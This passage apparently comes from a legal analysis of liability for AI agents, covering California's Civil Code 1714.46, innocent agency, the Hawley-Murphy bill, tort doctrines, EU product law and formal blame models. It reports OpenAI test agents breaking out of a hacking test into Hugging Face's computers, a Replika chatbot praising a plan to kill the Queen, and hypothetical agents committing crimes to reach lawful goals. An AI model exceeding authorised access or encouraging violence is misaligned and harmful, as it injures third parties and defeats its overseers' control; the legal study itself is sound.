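The suit mainly seeks an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. It also seeks attorneys' fees, but no damages. The injunction would still depend on what OpenAI knew, so if the agents broke out again, the company could say that it hadn't known about that incident either, although ignorance would be a weaker excuse after a court order. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry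 to change how it develops AI.

OpenAI calls Hugging Face "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". News reports from the weeks after the filing mention no ruling.

### Does barring an excuse supply the knowledge?

LASST relies on a new California law to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

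Air Canada had tried an argument of this kind. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused to pay and described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, cites the case as an example but acknowledges that no defendant is known to have succeeded with such a defence.

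Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the law might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final version allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

Section 1714.46 does not remove the need to prove knowledge. Plaintiffs have to prove every element of their claim, and a defendant can win by showing that one is missing. OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. That argument doesn't depend on who caused the harm, so OpenAI doesn't need to claim that the agents acted by themselves.

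LASST could reply that this is the banned excuse in different words, since the agents' autonomy is the reason nobody knew. But a judge who agreed would turn a ban on one defence into a rule that developers are presumed to know everything their systems do. The law also lets developers present evidence about whether a harm was foreseeable, which would make little sense if it presumed that they knew about the harm. OpenAI could also point out that the section concerns harm to the plaintiff, and that LASST's harm was lost staff time.

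The section should matter more in negligence cases. Another legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, confirms that the usual elements of negligence still apply, and none of them requires proof that the defendant knew harm would result. If the canteen company's agent bought oil containing peanuts and a child fell ill, the company could not use the agent's choice as a defense and would have to justify its decision to let the agent choose.

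### Crimes committed through someone else

Long before AI, criminal lawyers had to deal with crimes carried out by innocent people. In an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and a five-year-old child gave it to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder.

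Lawyers call a person in the position of this nurse or child an *innocent agent*. Anyone who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it personally. The *Model Penal Code* contains a version of this rule, and a federal statute punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they performed it themselves.

The doctrine adapts easily to AI when the user has a criminal purpose. Someone who tells an AI agent to hack a bank is guilty of the hacking, whether a court regards the AI as an innocent agent or just as a tool. It probably doesn't matter if the AI finds an unexpected way in, since the mother was still guilty even though she had not planned for a child to give the baby the poison.

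But innocent agency attributes only the act to the person behind it, so that person must also have a guilty mind. If the mother had honestly believed that the bottle contained medicine, the baby would still have died, but nobody would have committed murder. In the July incident, the doctrine could make the agents' acts OpenAI's acts, but prosecutors would still need to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in or knew about it.

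### When an AI agent gives the orders

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a case in which an AI agent plans a crime and hires people to carry out parts of it. Agents can already hire people for errands through a website called RentAHuman. In February 2026, one advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Krook fears that people could perform equally innocent-looking tasks without realising they were contributing to a crime.

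In one of the three cases Krook discusses, a user orders a crime from a team of AI agents, which then hire human helpers. This case is the easiest to resolve, because the user has the guilty mind and everyone who knew nothing is an innocent agent. In another, the user is anonymous, which is mainly a problem of evidence because nobody can establish what the user wanted.

The remaining case is much harder. A user sets the agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides to pursue it by committing a crime. The helpers do not know about the crime, and the user wanted nothing illegal. The doctrine of innocent agency normally holds a guilty person responsible for a crime they used an innocent person to commit, but here the helpers were used by the agent, which the law does not recognise as capable of guilt.

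Krook also compares AI systems to accessories, people who encourage or assist a crime that someone else commits. Before Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, he told a chatbot on the app Replika about his plan. It called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty, because English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. The chatbot's conduct fits the comparison, but an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime. English law cannot attribute that intention to a chatbot, and Replika's makers did not have it.

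Krook concludes that criminal law contains a responsibility gap, partly because neither developers nor users can predict what an agent will do. That conclusion is too broad, since people can be reckless about an agent they know to be unpredictable. It is more convincing to say that there may be nobody to convict if the user and the developer were both reasonably careful, or if the crime requires intention or knowledge.

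Krook proposes making it an intent-based offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public and for systemic risks, and users and hired helpers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The proposal for helpers is the least attractive, because a courier who delivers a parcel for an agent usually knows less about the plan than anyone else and has no control over the rest of it. Punishing the courier without proof of fault could create another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

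### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Ohm testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, the bill would amend the CFAA in three main ways:

- Operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
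- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit these offences, attempt them or conspire to commit them.

The rule for operators is hard to interpret because it combines knowledge with recklessness. According to Roll Call, Hawley had described the bill more simply, as making users liable for reckless deployment and AI companies liable for reckless design. An operator who knows that an agent *might* break into other computers and uses it anyway is reckless. If prosecutors had to prove that the operator knew it *would*, the bill would add little to existing law.

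Congress cannot punish past conduct under a new criminal law, so the bill could not apply to the July incident. The incident is still a good way to compare the rules:

| Rule | What prosecutors would have to prove | How it would fit the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA today | The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised | Badly, because OpenAI's staff learned of the break-in afterwards |
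| Bill's rule for operators | The operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage, or, in Hawley's version, deployed it recklessly | Depends on what the people who resumed the tests on 7 July understood |
| Bill's rule for developers | The developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Well, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had left available monitoring off |

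Under the rule for developers, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that someone was aware of a particular break-in, only that someone knew, or ought to have known, what the agent was capable of. This resembles Lauwaert and Oimann's view that foreseeing the kind of accident is enough for responsibility. It also brings the law closer to a control-based account, because developers would be guilty if they failed to restrain a system they could have restrained.

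But almost every developer of an advanced AI model knows that it can hack, so the knowledge requirement would exclude very few companies. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and engineers and lawyers have not yet agreed on which safeguards are reasonable for AI agents. This kind of uncertainty is common in civil negligence cases, but it is more troubling in a criminal law that, as Murphy suggested, could send executives to prison. The bill would be fairer if, like the *Model Penal Code*, it punished only gross departures from reasonable care.

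Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would necessarily help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply equally to every technology. Hawley and Murphy could answer that the Act is not neutral in practice, because its knowledge requirement fits human hackers but lets the makers of autonomous ones escape liability. They also face political opposition, since most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would avoid the dispute over reasonable safeguards by making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

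## Laws that attach liability to whoever makes, runs or supervises the system

Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, has precedents in civil law, where courts have long made some people pay for harm they tried hard to prevent. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and someone who keeps a tiger pays if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. These rules base liability on a connection between the person who pays and the cause of the harm, regardless of what anyone intended. Which company is liable for an AI system therefore depends on which connection the law uses.

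### Careless people and defective products

Negligence is the ordinary basis for a civil claim, and it can apply to a developer, a deployer and a user at the same time. It means failing to take reasonable care, which is hard to define in a new industry. Companies often argue in their defence that they followed industry practice. An American court rejected that defence after two tugs lost their barges in a storm in 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. OpenAI could face the same argument about its monitoring software even if no other developer monitored such tests.

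The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit has warned that what passes for reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards become more settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

Liability for defective products has a different basis. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California upheld an award to Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Most of the judges inferred that the company had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor thought it should pay even if it had not been careless, because it was in the best position to reduce the danger and could spread the cost of injuries among its customers. Courts across the country later adopted much of his reasoning.

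The injured person still has to prove a defect. That is easy when a bottle explodes, but many American states require people who claim that a product's design is defective to show that a safer design was feasible. A court then has to examine the company's choices much as it would in a negligence case.

### Employers and a drunken sailor

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. The rule doesn't usually cover independent contractors. American courts distinguish the two mainly by whether the employer had the right to control how the person did the work, even if it never used that right. A bakery that sets its van driver's route and hours has to pay if he carelessly hits a cyclist, but it normally doesn't if the driver works for a courier firm that makes its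 own arrangements.

The right-to-control test identifies the employer but doesn't explain why an employer should pay for something it never ordered. A federal appeals court gave an explanation in 1968, in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*. A Coast Guard sailor named Lane came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. On his way aboard, he turned wheels that controlled the dock's valves. Water poured in, the ship slid off its supports and the dock partly sank.

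The government argued that Lane had not been serving any purpose of his employer. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway, because a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. A ship's crew passes through somebody else's dock at all hours, and some of the sailors are drunk. The government could be liable even if nobody had foreseen that one of them would play with the valves.

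Friendly didn't base this on incentives. He suspected that making shipowners pay would prevent fewer accidents than leaving the loss with dock owners, who could put locks on their valves. He added that the government would not have been liable if Lane had burned down the bar where he had been drinking, because the Coast Guard's activities created no special risk of that.

The right-to-control test fits AI agents fairly well, because a company that deploys an agent can choose its tools and accounts and stop it mid-task. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign. But a company that rents an agent from a developer controls only part of how it works, and might say that it has merely hired a contractor. The test in *Bushey* avoids that dispute because it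 depends on the risks the business creates. For example, attacks on other people's computers are a characteristic risk of testing how well agents can hack.

Vicarious liability is technically difficult to apply to an AI agent because it passes on responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, and an AI agent cannot commit a wrong because it is not a legal person. A court would have to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. This is Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent", and it works better here than in criminal law because the employer doesn't need a guilty mind. In a negligence case, the court also wouldn't have to decide what the software knew, because it could ask how a careful employee would have behaved.

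Agency law may apply to a system's vendor as well as its deployer. A court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. As PYMNTS explains, that could make the vendor directly liable as well as the employers.

### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

People who keep wild animals or carry out "abnormally dangerous" activities are strictly liable for the resulting harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite.

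The traditional rule for dogs is more lenient, making owners strictly liable for a bite only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Many American states now make them liable for the first bite too. The woman whose dog had already bitten three visitors would have to pay the postman even if she didn't know it was attacking him, because she knew it was dangerous. A similar rule for AI would cover OpenAI, which knew that its models could hack because it was measuring how well they did it.

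For dangerous activities, many American courts look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by judges, scholars and practitioners. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because so few organisations have the computing power, and expects the main issue to be whether it creates such a risk.

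He is probably right about training. His claim is more doubtful for deployment, because the *Restatement* treats electricity transmission as common even where a single company does it, since the wires are everywhere. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a judge could say the same about AI. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for the first requirement, that AI is dangerous despite reasonable care, because OpenAI had left available monitoring off. It is also unclear whether the harm, which was to computers and data, would count as physical.

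### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats an AI system as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its developer as the manufacturer. Injured people have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but not that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

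According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias, by contrast, thought that a machine's makers could not be responsible for what it learned to do. The directive also differs from Sparrow, who thought that programmers could pass on the risk by warning the army, because it does not treat a warning as enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

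The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its updates or learning algorithms introduce after the sale. The product stays within the "manufacturer's control" for as long as the company can supply software updates. This idea of control is much less demanding than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, and easier to prove in court, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the system.

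The care home shows how the directive might work. Its software is meant to prevent harm by waking the carer in an emergency. A court should consider whether a product with that kind of purpose, such as a smoke alarm, failed to prevent the harm. It should also consider the foreseeable effects of other products on the software, which could include new mattresses. The resident's family might not be able to show what the software had learned. But if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they need only show that a defect is likely, and the court will then presume one unless the developer rebuts it.

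The developer could reply that its software missed fewer emergencies than hourly rounds did, and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. A court might agree, so liability without fault does not cover every harm. Whether the developer is liable depends largely on how safe the public is entitled to expect an AI system to be.

The developer has another defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was in its control, even with the most advanced knowledge available. Member states can exclude this "development risk defence" for some types of product. The defence would probably fail in the care home case, because someone could have tried the sensors with a different mattress. Its effect on AI models is harder to predict. A developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed a particular dangerous behaviour, while the injured person could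 answer that the defect was the model's general unpredictability, which everyone knew about. If courts accept the developer's argument, some of the harms that worried Matthias will go uncompensated under the directive.

Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't claim. Neither could a job applicant whom a hiring system rejected because of her age, since discrimination alone doesn't count as damage. A company that only uses an AI system is not normally liable. It becomes liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the system, or if it substantially modifies the system outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

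The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depended on proving someone's fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a fault caused the harm. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that a parliamentary committee considered the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. People harmed by a careless deployer will mostly have to rely on their own country's rules.

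### The company as driver and as author

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, including for speeding. They must still take over if the car gives them proper notice, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

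A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Parliament thus dealt with punishment, regulation and compensation separately instead of placing all three on one person. The Act also makes it harder to turn the person in the car into one of Elish's moral crumple zones, because regulators can authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely without anyone watching the road. The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because her car needed constant supervision. This approach depends on a regulator that knows what the system is for and can test it before it reaches the public, which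 is much easier with a car than with an AI agent that can take on almost any task. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the information and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier reports. On this reasoning, Google is liable for the summaries because they are its own statements, even if no employee wrote or read them. The Air Canada tribunal reached a similar result about the airline's chatbot.

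Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for Google's AI summaries if it stands. He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of them and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary. He is right, though, that if companies were liable for human writers' mistakes but not for AI's, they would have a strong reason to replace the writers with AI.

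Google both built the system and published its summaries, so the court did not have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was liable. The question would be harder if a newspaper published summaries from another company's model. Under the court's reasoning, the newspaper would probably be liable, because readers would take the summaries as its own.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits, telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that companies expecting to pay for harm have a financial reason to look for risks before they release a system.

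Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applied this to AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September. He compared them to tools, saying that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees this as the clearest statement so far from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, adds that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they "break loose". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed this, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed their instructions.

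Ferguson's comparison works for a user who tells an agent to rob a bank. It fits the July incident less well, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They could be said to have followed instructions only if their actions are described very broadly. The better argument is that companies are responsible for their tools even when the tools don't follow instructions. If a crane swings the wrong way and hits a passer-by, the building firm can't excuse itself by saying that it had directed the crane the other way.

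The FTC can act against an unfair practice without proving that the company meant any harm, but it must show a substantial injury that people could not avoid. Ferguson insisted on the injury requirement in 2024, when he opposed penalising Rytr for making an AI writing tool that customers could use to write fake reviews. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers their safety controls for agents and their handling of consumer data. News of it came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can also enforce such commitments.

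Other lawyers doubt that existing law is enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes that would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds important gaps in liability, especially for model developers. The CLAIM Act would extend developers' liability, but it would also move American law away from basing companies' liability on wrongdoing, a larger change than Bessent's remark suggests.

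### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Every rule so far needs someone to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, therefore propose sorting AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. As Farrar reports, they took the idea from medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from wild animals:

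| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | *Pomeranians*: New York City's business chatbot, whose owner must correct mistakes and compensate people | *Foxes*: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed, which society mostly tolerates |
| High risk | *Pit bulls*: a system that prioritises emergency patients, which needs closer regulation | *Wolves*: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

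Medieval people killed wolves because they had no owner who could control them or pay for the sheep they killed. Liability stops working in the same way when no one can control an AI system or pay for the harm it causes. A court can do very little about such a system, so lawmakers have to prevent it from appearing or find someone to hold liable for it.

Farrar seems wrong to present the July incident as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI acknowledged the agents as its own and could stop the test, so by the scheme's two criteria they were pit bulls that their owner had failed to contain. The confusion may come from the word "domestication", which the Harvard group uses for how responsive a system is to the person or company using it. An unresponsive system can still have an owner. If disobedience were enough to make a system a wolf, developers would become less accountable as their control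 got worse.

### One bad purchase, several defendants

To compare the rules, suppose the canteen company rents its purchasing agent from a developer. A school cook asks the agent for the cheapest frying oil, it buys one containing peanut oil, and a child with an allergy falls ill. The developer could have made the agent check ingredients, the company could have restricted it to approved products, and the cook could have read the label.

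| Rule | Who would probably have to pay | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any of the three who was careless | Failure to take reasonable care |
| EU directive | The developer, if the agent was defective | It made the product and can still update it |
| Right-to-control test | The canteen company, for the cook's carelessness and perhaps for the agent's choice | It directs their work |
| *Bushey* | The canteen company, if a court extends the case to software | Wrong orders are a characteristic risk of automated purchasing |
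| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Nobody | Buying food is not abnormally dangerous |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | Reasonable care is no defence |

A control-based account would hold all three responsible to some degree, but most of these rules make one company liable. This can be sensible, because the child's family need to know whom to sue, and the company that pays can try to recover part of the money from the others. Under the directive, the cook's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the child, but in the American Tesla case the jury divided the fault between the driver and the company. Developers and deployers can also agree in advance how to share the cost, though PYMNTS reports that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators.

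The user's consent may not protect a developer either. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity AI's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts, although the account holders had told it to. The court considered it decisive that Amazon had not given permission. The case is on appeal.

If only the developer were liable, the canteen company would have less reason to check the agent it was giving its account to, but if only the canteen company were liable, the developer could sell an agent that ignores allergies. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, offers a compromise. Developers could be strictly liable, while deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes but could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability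 Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This protects the family if the developer is insolvent, but it could also release a careless deployer just because the developer has money.

### The case against strict liability

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argues that separate liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. He also thinks it is too early to apply ordinary tort law to AI, because the norms are still forming. Weil wrote *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) in reply.

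Frazier's point about norms is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability. In a negligence case, a court needs norms to decide what a careful developer would have done. Under strict liability it doesn't have to decide that, but it may still need norms to decide whether a product was defective, as the care home case shows.

Strict liability can also affect whether a company carries out an activity at all, whereas courts in negligence cases usually examine only how the company carried it out. Suppose a test would earn a developer $2 million but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $300 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 million. A careful developer would expect to pay nothing under negligence law and would run the test. If it were strictly liable, it would expect to lose $1 million overall and would cancel.

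The same arithmetic supports Frazier's worry about innovation. If the test would also bring $5 million of benefits to patients or other companies, society would gain from it, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it because the developer wouldn't receive those benefits. Defenders of strict liability can answer that governments should pay for valuable research openly, through grants or prizes, and not leave accident victims to subsidise it. This is a good answer in principle, but it relies on governments to recognise which research is valuable.

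A small developer with only $100 million can't pay $300 million in damages, so its expected bill for the test is $1 million and it would go ahead. Strict liability therefore deters mainly the companies that can pay. Lawmakers could require insurance, which would help if insurers could price the risk, but it would also make it harder for small companies to compete. Frazier is right that they would suffer, but it doesn't follow that strangers should bear the risk instead.

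The largest harms would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter them. He has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the disaster the same conduct might have caused. A company would then pay for the risk while it was still solvent. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

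Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* opposes much of the push for wider liability but concedes that those behind it "have a point", and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear every risk themselves. The disagreement is then about how much of the loss developers should bear, and whether courts or contracts should assign it to them.

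Liability also does little to restrain governments. Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, notes that many governments are immune from liability claims by default, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. Sparrow's autonomous bomber would belong to an air force, so even the strictest liability for developers might never apply to the people who sent it.

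## How intention, blame and control have been put into numbers

The jurors who found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash in Key Largo had no formula to calculate that percentage. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas for intention, blame, and how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine. Most of the formulas for intention and blame use *structural causal models*, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others.

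### A model with two variables

Suppose a developer is about to test how well its AI agents can hack. Let S be 1 if it runs the test with safeguards and 0 if it runs the test without them. Let B be 1 if the agents break into somebody else's computers and 0 if they don't. Luck also affects B, because the agents may or may not stumble on a way out. To represent luck, imagine a number U drawn at random from 1 to 100. The equation for B has two parts:

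- If S = 0, then B = 1 whenever U is 10 or less.
- If S = 1, then B = 1 whenever U is 2 or less.

The chance of a break-in is therefore 0.10 without safeguards and 0.02 with them. To find the safeguards' effect, researchers set S by hand, leave everything else alone and solve for B, which they call an *intervention*. Past records could give a different answer. For example, if developers used safeguards only for their most dangerous tests, the records might make safeguards look harmful.

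The same equations also apply to past events. If the developer left the safeguards off and the agents broke in, U must have been 10 or less. Safeguards would have stopped the agents unless U was 1 or 2, so there is an 80% chance that they would have prevented this break-in. Before the test, the developer could have known only that safeguards would lower the risk by 8 percentage points. The victim's lawyer would quote the 80%, and the developer's lawyer the 8 points. The 80% also assumes that safeguards never cause a break-in that would not have happened without them, which nobody can check for a single test.

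### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their measure of blame on what someone could expect before acting. They compare the action a that the person chose with each alternative a′ that was available:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

- δ is the probability of the harm under a minus its probability under a′, or 0 if a′ was at least as risky.
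- c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions to the person, such as money, effort or danger.
- max(c(a′) − c(a), 0) is the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if the alternative was no more expensive.
- N is a number greater than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less a high cost excuses.

If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result determines the degree.

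The formula includes costs because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Doing nothing raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame Bob for it.

In the hacking test, δ is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. If safeguards cost 20 units more and N is 100, the cost factor is 80/100, or 0.8, and the developer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064. But the developer could also have cancelled the test. That would have removed the risk completely, at the price of results worth 60 units:

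| Alternative | δ | Extra cost | Degree if N = 100 | Degree if N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test with safeguards | 0.08 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| Cancel the test | 0.10 | 60 | 0.040 | 0.094 |

The developer is to blame mainly for not using safeguards if N is 100, and mainly for running the test at all if N is 1,000. The choice of N therefore affects both what the developer should have done and how much blame it deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and accept that the discount for cost is somewhat subjective.

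The degree of 0.064 is small mainly because a break-in was unlikely, and it doesn't mean that the developer is 6.4% to blame. It would be the same if no break-in had happened, and it doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be unless the modeller chooses a larger N for more serious harms.

Another problem is that the developer's own preferences determine the costs. A developer twice as averse to spending money would count the safeguards as costing 40 units, which would cut its degree of blameworthiness to 0.048, even though greed should not be an excuse. One could use a reasonable person's preferences instead, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about what those are.

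### Whose estimate of the risk

Suppose the developer had believed that the risk was only 0.03 without safeguards and 0.02 with them. With N still at 100, the degree is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 compared with using safeguards, and 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012 compared with cancelling the test. The developer's degree is the higher of the two, so it falls from 0.064 to 0.012. A developer that had never considered the risk would score 0, which would reward companies for not looking for risks.

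Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by letting the modeller replace unreasonable beliefs. Someone who drives after several bottles of beer may honestly think an accident unlikely, but they would not use his estimate. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a certain heart condition, they would use the probabilities the doctor would have had if he had read the warning. If the developer should have known that the true risks were 0.10 and 0.02, its degree goes back up to 0.064.

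The formula is close to the legal standard of recklessness when the modeller uses the developer's own estimates, and close to negligence when the modeller uses the estimates the developer should have had. The second version is fairer to victims, but somebody has to decide what the developer should have known. In OpenAI's case, that depends on what its staff should have concluded from the signs in May, which can't be calculated from the equations.

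### Whether the developer intended the break-in

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. Applying this to the developer requires knowing what it wants. Suppose the test results are worth 60 units to it, safeguards cost 20, and a break-in would cost it 100 in legal bills and lost business. Without safeguards, a 10% chance of a break-in gives it an expected 60 − 10 = 50 units. With them, the chance falls to 2% and it expects 60 − 20 − 2 = 38, so it leaves them off.

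Suppose the risk of a break-in had been 0.10 whatever the developer did. The developer would have expected 50 units without safeguards and 30 with them, so it would still have left them off. By this definition, it did not intend the break-in. Now suppose instead that, with the original risks, it could have kept the 20 units either way. It would have expected 58 units with safeguards and would have used them, so it did intend to save money.

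The developer is therefore blameworthy to some degree for a harm it did not intend. It would not be to blame under an intent-based account that considered only purposes, but it would be under a control-based account, because it had the power to reduce the risk and did not use it. Under a broader intent-based account, it could still count as reckless if it knew how likely the harm was.

An agent can also intend harm without being blameworthy for it. For example, Jones poisons Smith, intending to kill him and not knowing that a second man would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If the second man was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0.

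A developer that hoped the agents would damage a competitor would also score 0.064 if its costs were the same, because the formula doesn't include motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility and don't propose a way to combine them. Ordinary people also seem to separate some of these. Carro and Lagnado found that, across the three versions of their bank-hacking story, participants rated the AI higher than the user as a cause (73 to 60) but blamed the two about equally (65 to 62).

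The malicious developer might also want to save money, and either motive could be enough to make it leave the safeguards off. Guaranteeing only one outcome would then not change its decision, so under a simple test it would wrongly count as intending neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed anyway, would remove a person's reason for acting. They count the person as intending to affect everything in that set.

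The answer also depends on how the modeller divides events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if a single variable covers both, they intended to kill him. Anscombe complained that people try to change their intentions by making a little speech to themselves, and a modeller can change the intention a model assigns to someone in much the same way, by adding a variable.

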